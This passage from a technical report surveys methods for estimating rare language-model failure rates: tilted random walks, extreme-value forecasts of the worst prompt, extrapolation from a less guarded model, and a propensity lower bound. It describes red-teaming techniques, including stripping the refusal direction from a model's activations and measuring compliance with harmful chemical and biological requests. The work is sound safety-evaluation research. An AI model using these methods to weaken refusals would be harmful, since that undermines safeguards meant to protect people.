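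To estimate μ, the tester would draw prompts from P, run the method on each and average the results. As with single responses, a small run per prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate. The tester must be able to make the model continue a partial response, and the best grouping requires access to the model's activations.

### A random walk through a tilted distribution

Instead of raising a threshold, the tester can make high-scoring responses gradually more likely. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample responses y to a fixed prompt from

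M_β(y) = M(y) e^(βs(y)) / Z(β),

where M is the original model, s(y) is a score, β sets the strength of the tilt, and Z(β) is an unknown constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The walk cuts the current response at a random token and lets the original model write a new ending. For responses of fixed length, the model's probabilities for the old and new endings cancel from the acceptance rule, leaving

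acceptance probability = min(1, e^(β[s(new) − s(old)])).

The tester therefore needs the model's text but not its probabilities. Dorman and colleagues run the walk at several values of β, add some ordinary samples, and solve a set of equations for the unknown constants. They then reweight all the samples to the original distribution.

Dorman and colleagues' estimates are consistent but biased, because a walk of finite length still depends on its starting point and the constants are estimates too. They tested the method by estimating how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. It produced estimates orders of magnitude below the probabilities that could be measured with 4.2 million ordinary responses. But doubling the length of the walks changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their full value, so they think these are probably right only to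 an order of magnitude.

If P is a language model, the same walk can edit prompts instead of responses. An attacker with unknown probabilities could then supply the starting prompts, because they stop affecting the result once the walk is long enough. The score would still have to rise gradually towards failure, and Dorman and colleagues note that a score that is zero almost everywhere needs a smoother substitute.

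### Forecasting the worst prompt

Extrapolation estimates rates beyond the range of the samples by assuming that a pattern continues. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the highest failure probability f(x) among n prompts from a much smaller test set. Write q(n) for the value of f(x) that only one prompt in n exceeds. Their method, based on extreme-value theory, assumes that for large n

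log[−log q(n)] = A − B log n,

where A and B are constants fitted to the ten highest values of f(x) in the test.

Every tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent of q(n) by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, so the forecast is that one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability above 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2 per cent, and one in 100,000 has a failure probability above 1.7 per cent.

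Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate directly from the model's token probabilities. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the values. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72 per cent of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

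The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, and the log-normal forecast was too low 72 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues call both methods biased because an unbiased forecast should be too low half the time. This report uses "unbiased" differently, to mean that the average estimate equals the true value.

A smaller test counted responses that contained a keyword for each substance, using 100 or 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 0.5.

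The fitted curve gives the worst f(x), which is different from the failure rate μ, but it also gives the probability of at least one failure in n responses. Forecasts of that probability from 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that the test is large enough to show the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues didn't test a change in the prompt distribution, and never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. The fit uses only ten prompts, so it is also sensitive to which prompts are sampled.

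### Extrapolating from a less guarded model

A tester with access to a model's internals can make a version that seldom refuses, for example by removing the direction in its activations associated with refusal. The tester then mixes the two models' scores for each token:

mixed score = a · (original score) + (1 − a) · (less guarded score).

Harmful responses are common at a = 0, and the model is the original at a = 1. The tester measures the compliance rate at values of a where the rate is between about 1 and 50 per cent, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to a = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

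A straight line is plausible because, if compliance depended on a single choice between two tokens, the log-odds of complying would be exactly linear in a. The logarithm of a small probability is almost the same as its log-odds, but at 50 per cent the two differ, which makes the fitted line too shallow. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶, a line through the points at 50 and 1 per cent gives about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Over a whole response, the linear trend is an empirical pattern and may not hold for other models or behaviours.

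Among HarmBench requests that Qwen 3 4B refused 100 times in a row, this method could pick out those the model complies with at least once in 100,000 tries. It did this as well as naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and better than importance sampling. But this only tests whether the method ranks requests correctly, since estimates that were all ten times too high would give the same ranking.

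The method can also miss a kind of failure that the less guarded model rarely produces. Suppose the original model complies openly once in a million responses and inside a fictional story once in 100,000. If the less guarded model nearly always complies openly and seldom writes a story, the line follows the rate of open compliance and gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶, though the true rate is 11 times higher.

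### A lower bound on the rate

Sometimes it is enough to show that a model fails at least a certain share of the time. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, uses a lower bound called the propensity bound. For a fixed prompt, computing this bound doesn't require the attacker's probabilities, but it does require probabilities for the responses.

Take a prompt x and an altered model M′ that gives only harmful responses to it. Each response y has weight w(y) = M(y|x)/M′(y|x), and the average weight is f(x) if M′ can produce every harmful response that M can. The bound averages the logarithm of the weight instead. Let M_fail be the distribution of the original model's harmful responses, so that M(y|x) = f(x) M_fail(y) whenever y is harmful. Then

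log w(y) = log f(x) − log[M′(y|x)/M_fail(y)].

Averaging over responses from M′ gives

average of log w = log f(x) − D(M′‖M_fail).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D is never negative, so the average is at most log f(x). The average equals log f(x) only if M′ produces harmful responses in the same proportions as the original model. If M′ omits some kinds of harmful response, the bound still holds.

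For example, suppose the weight is 10⁻⁶ for 90 per cent of responses and 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the rest. The average weight is 10⁻⁵, which is f(x). Exponentiating the average logarithm gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so the bound is a factor of 6.4 below f(x), however many responses the tester samples. But the bound is less sensitive to rare large weights, so with 100 responses its relative standard error is about 14 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for the average weight.

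A harmless response would have a weight of zero, and the logarithm of zero would make the bound useless. Replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a score that is always positive avoids this. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce bounds both how often and to what degree responses meet a stated criterion. It trains agents to write realistic prompts that bring out the behaviour. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* explains that the bound gives these agents a smoother reward when the behaviour is too rare to learn from.

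A bound on f(x) applies only to the prompt x. To bound μ, the tester can average the bounds over prompts drawn from P. If the prompts come from an attacker, the tester must again weight each bound by P(x)/Q(x).

If a developer won't release a model with a failure rate above 10⁻⁶, a precisely measured lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁶ is enough to rule out release. A lower bound of 10⁻⁹ doesn't show that the model is safe, because the true rate could still be 10⁻³.

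### How the methods compare

The table includes importance weighting for comparison. The last column gives the rarest events for which researchers compared the method with independent values.

| Method | Access needed | Bias | Rarest events checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting prompts (Wu and Hilton) | P(x)/Q(x) and the model's outputs | None with exact, normalised weights | Single tokens, about 10⁻⁹ |
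| Weighting responses (Angell and colleagues) | An altered model and both models' token probabilities | None with exact weights | Harmful responses, about 10⁻⁴ |
| RareTrap | Prompts and responses, with a P that the tester builds | Small without ties, larger with them | Long or repetitive responses, in four settings within reach of direct sampling |
| Weighted Ensemble | Ability to continue partial responses; activations help | None | Toxic stories, about 10⁻⁵ |
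| Tilted random walk | Ability to rewrite endings, and a graded score | Shrinks as the walks get longer | Text features, as far as 4.2 million responses reach |
| Forecasting the worst prompt | f(x) for every test prompt | Depends on the shape of the tail | Worst of 90,000 prompts |
| Extrapolating between models | Token scores from both models | Depends on the trend staying linear | Compliance at least once in 100,000 responses (ranking only) |
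| Propensity bound | An altered model and both models' token probabilities | Never above the true value on average | The bound follows from a proof |

The values in the last column aren't directly comparable, because a single token is much easier to check than a harmful response. For harmful responses to requests that a model should refuse, estimates have been checked against direct counts only down to rates of about 10⁻⁴. A tester who needs an unbiased estimate without Q(x) can use Weighted Ensemble or splitting with fixed levels, but both require prompts drawn from P and a graded score or some other sign that a response is approaching failure.
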